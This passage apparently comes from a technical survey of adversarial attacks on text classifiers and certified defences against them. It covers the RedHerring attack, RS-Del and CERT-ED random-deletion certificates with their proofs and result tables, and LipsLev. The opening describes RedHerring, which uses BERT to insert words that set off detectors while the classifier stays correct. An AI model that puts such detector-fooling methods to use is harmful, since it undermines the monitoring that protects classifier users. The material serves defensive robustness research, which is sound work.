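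The attack finds a word that matters to the classifier and uses BERT to suggest words to insert next to it. It prioritises insertions that set off the detector while the classifier still gives the right label. Across four datasets and three detectors, this lowered average detection accuracy by 20 to 71 percentage points, while classification accuracy stayed the same or rose. The detector based on Mozes and colleagues' rare-word rule had the largest drops. A program did alter the text, but Rusert counts the alarms as errors because the classifier is still right and a moderator would find no wrong decision to correct. Adding a check on the classifier's confidence, which requires no retraining, brought detection accuracy back up to as much as 80%.

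Rusert's detectors only raise alarms, but systems such as RAPID also act on their alarms. On a task with two labels, RAPID looks for changes to the flagged text that reverse the classifier's answer. A false alarm would turn a correct answer into a wrong one without the attacker having to fool the classifier. Nobody has reported testing RedHerring against RAPID, which uses a different kind of detector.

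### A guarantee from deleting characters at random

Each of these defences did well until somebody tried a different attack. A certificate avoids this problem because it covers every attack within a set number of edits. *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) derives one for edit distance from a simple procedure. The system makes many copies of the text, deletes each character of each copy with probability *p*, runs an ordinary classifier on what is left, and outputs the most common label.

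Let μ be the probability that the classifier gives this label after a random deletion. Suppose an attacker now replaces *r* characters. The original and altered texts share all their other characters, in the same order, and the proof compares what happens when only shared characters can remain:

1. With probability *p*^*r*, the random deletion removes all *r* of the original characters that the attacker replaced. Let *q* be the probability that the classifier gives the label in this case.
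2. In all other cases, which have a total probability of 1 − *p*^*r*, the classifier can at most give the label every time. Hence μ ≤ *p*^*r* · *q* + 1 − *p*^*r*, and so *p*^*r* · *q* ≥ μ − 1 + *p*^*r*.
3. In the altered text, the deletion removes all *r* of the attacker's characters with the same probability, *p*^*r*. What remains again comes only from the shared characters, so the classifier gives the label with the same probability *q*.
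4. The label's score on the altered text, μ′, is therefore at least *p*^*r* · *q*, which gives

μ′ ≥ μ − 1 + *p*^*r*

The same reasoning gives a lower bound of *p*^*r* · μ if the attacker inserts *r* characters and 1 − (1 − μ)/*p*^*r* if the attacker deletes *r* characters. Neither is below the bound for replacements, so replacements are the worst case. Huang and colleagues prove that they remain so for any mixture of the three. Random deletion alone is thus enough to protect against insertions and replacements as well as deletions.

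With two labels, the answer stays the same as long as μ′ is above one half. Setting μ − 1 + *p*^*r* ≥ 1/2 and solving for *r* gives the certified radius, the number of edits the guarantee covers:

*r* = log(3/2 − μ) / log *p*, rounded down

For a score of 0.95 and a deletion rate of 0.9, this is log 0.55 / log 0.9 = 5.67, so the guarantee covers five edits. Since 0.9⁵ is 0.590, five edits leave a score of at least 0.540. Since 0.9⁶ is 0.531, six edits could lower the score to 0.481, and the label might change.

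The guarantee does not depend on what the attacker knows. Huang and colleagues assume an attacker with unlimited computing power and full knowledge of the model, the certificate and the source of randomness. The uncertainty comes from estimating μ, because a text of *n* characters has 2^*n* possible deletions, too many to try. The system uses a few thousand copies with random deletions to estimate a cautious lower limit for μ, so the certificate is correct with a chosen probability, such as 95%.

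A useful radius requires a very high deletion rate. With *p* at 0.5, a score of 0.95 does not guarantee robustness to even one edit, and with *p* at 0.9, a perfect score guarantees it for only six. But an average SST-2 sentence has about 106 characters, and deleting 90% of them leaves about 11 scattered letters. A classifier is unlikely to score near 0.95 when judging a review's sentiment from so little text.

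Huang and colleagues tested the method on a classifier that separates malicious computer programs from harmless ones. Program files are long enough to be classified even after most of their content is deleted. At a deletion rate of 99.5%, accuracy on one collection was 96.5%, compared with 98.9% without the defence. The median radius was 137 bytes, and the highest possible at that rate is 138. For the median file, the guarantee covered changes to about 0.06% of its length.

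### Deleting words instead of characters

To apply the method to text, Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024), in *CERT-ED*, delete whole words and extend the proof to more than two labels. By the same argument as before, *r* edits can lower the score of the leading label by at most 1 − *p*^*r* and raise that of the runner-up by at most the same amount. If their scores are μ₁ and μ₂, the label is safe as long as μ₁ − μ₂ ≥ 2(1 − *p*^*r*), so the radius is

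*r* = log(1 − (μ₁ − μ₂)/2) / log *p*, rounded down

They trained a RoBERTa classifier on texts with randomly deleted words. Each guarantee required 1,000 random copies to choose the label and 4,000 to estimate the radius. Besides AG-News and IMDb, they tested three collections that attackers might have more reason to target. SpamAssassin contains emails, and LUN and SatNews contain reliable and unreliable news. The last two columns come from a separate test on 1,000 texts per collection, in which DeepWordBug attacked each system directly and the deletion rate was always 90%.

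| Data | Average words | Deletion rate (%) | Clean, RoBERTa (%) | Clean, CERT-ED (%) | Median radius (words) | DeepWordBug, RoBERTa (%) | DeepWordBug, CERT-ED (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News | 38 | 80 | 94.8 | 93.3 | 2 | 43.5 | 56.9 |
| IMDb | 231 | 90 | 93.5 | 88.3 | 2 | 30.0 | 49.9 |
| SpamAssassin | 228 | 90 | 98.0 | 97.8 | 6 | 80.2 | 94.3 |
| LUN | 270 | 90 | 99.2 | 98.3 | 6 | 78.5 | 93.3 |
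| SatNews | 385 | 95 | 94.2 | 92.1 | 8 | 61.4 | 81.8 |

IMDb reviews are about as long as the emails, but the guarantees for them are much smaller and the defence reduces clean accuracy more. Huang and colleagues suggest that sentiment can depend on a single word such as "not", which random deletion usually removes. Signs of spam or unreliable news tend to be spread over the whole text, so a random tenth of the words still contains some.

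These guarantees count edited words, but they also cover misspellings, including those that defeated the shared codes. Changing any character inside a word alters one word. Inserting or removing a space counts as two word edits, because it turns one word into two different ones or the reverse. A radius of two words therefore covers every single-character edit. At least half of the AG-News texts have such a radius, and CERT-ED misclassified 6.7% of all texts, so at least 43% are both correctly classified and safe against any one character edit, apart from the small chance of error in each estimate. Nobody has proved anything about such edits for the spelling recogniser or the shared codes.

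A guarantee of six words may still be of little use against a spammer, who can rewrite a whole paragraph or add harmless sentences. Against direct attacks, which went beyond the certified radius, CERT-ED restored about 26% of the accuracy lost to DeepWordBug on AG-News and 81% on SpamAssassin. These figures may overstate its robustness, because Huang and colleagues counted any attack still running after ten minutes as a failure, and the system slows attacks by running the classifier 100 times for every query. On SatNews, every CLARE attack ran out of time.

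### Limiting what one edit can do

Random deletion needs thousands of runs of the classifier for each text. LipsLev, a certified robustness method from Abad Rocamora and colleagues, needs only one. It builds into the network a limit on how far a single edit can move its scores.

Let *g*(*x*) be the margin of the winning label on text *x*, and suppose that one character edit changes any margin by at most *G*. After *r* edits, the margin is still at least *g*(*x*) − *rG*. The certified radius is therefore *g*(*x*)/*G*, rounded down. If the margin is 2.3 and *G* is 1, no two edits can change the label.

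*G* is a Lipschitz constant, an upper limit on how much a function's output can change for each unit of change in its input. LipsLev calculates a constant for each layer of the network and multiplies these constants together. Because the layers process sequences of vectors rather than strings, it measures changes between layers with a version of edit distance that adds up the sizes of the differences between vectors. The product is usually far too high, since it allows for one edit having the worst possible effect in every layer at once. For an SST-2 classifier with ordinary training, *G* was between 129 and 2,850, depending on the measure of vector size, and LipsLev could not certify any texts.

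The network therefore divides each layer's output by that layer's constant throughout training, which keeps *G* at or below 1. This makes certificates possible but makes the classifier much less accurate. In one comparison on SST-2, clean accuracy was 87.2% with ordinary training and 66.6% with the limit.

LipsLev produced the AG-News certificates mentioned earlier, which cover 38.80% of texts for one edit and 13.93% for two. The one-edit figure is slightly lower than the 43% calculated for CERT-ED, which also had a much more accurate classifier. LipsLev's certificates are certain, but each of CERT-ED's has a small chance of being wrong. Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained three versions of the classifier for each dataset. The table shows the one with the highest certified accuracy for one edit, with all figures in percent. "Exact" is the share of texts that the classifier got right after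 every possible single edit.

| Data | Clean | One edit, exact | One edit, certified | Two edits, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News | 74.80 | 62.07 | 38.80 | 13.93 |
| SST-2 | 69.69 | 45.22 | 18.69 | 1.83 |
| IMDb | 74.57 | 67.43 | 31.37 | 5.90 |
| Fake-News | 98.00 | 92.00 | 91.33 | 75.33 |

The certificate for Fake-News comes within a point of the exact figure, although that test used only 50 texts. On the other three datasets, it fails to certify between a third and more than half of the safe texts. Shorter texts are harder to certify. On SST-2, the certified sentences averaged 127 characters and the rest averaged 98.

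LipsLev works only for small convolutional networks that process single characters. Current language models are Transformers, whose attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant unless researchers modify them. Most of these models also use subword tokenisation, so any bound on an edit's effect would have to account for the tokeniser as well as the network.
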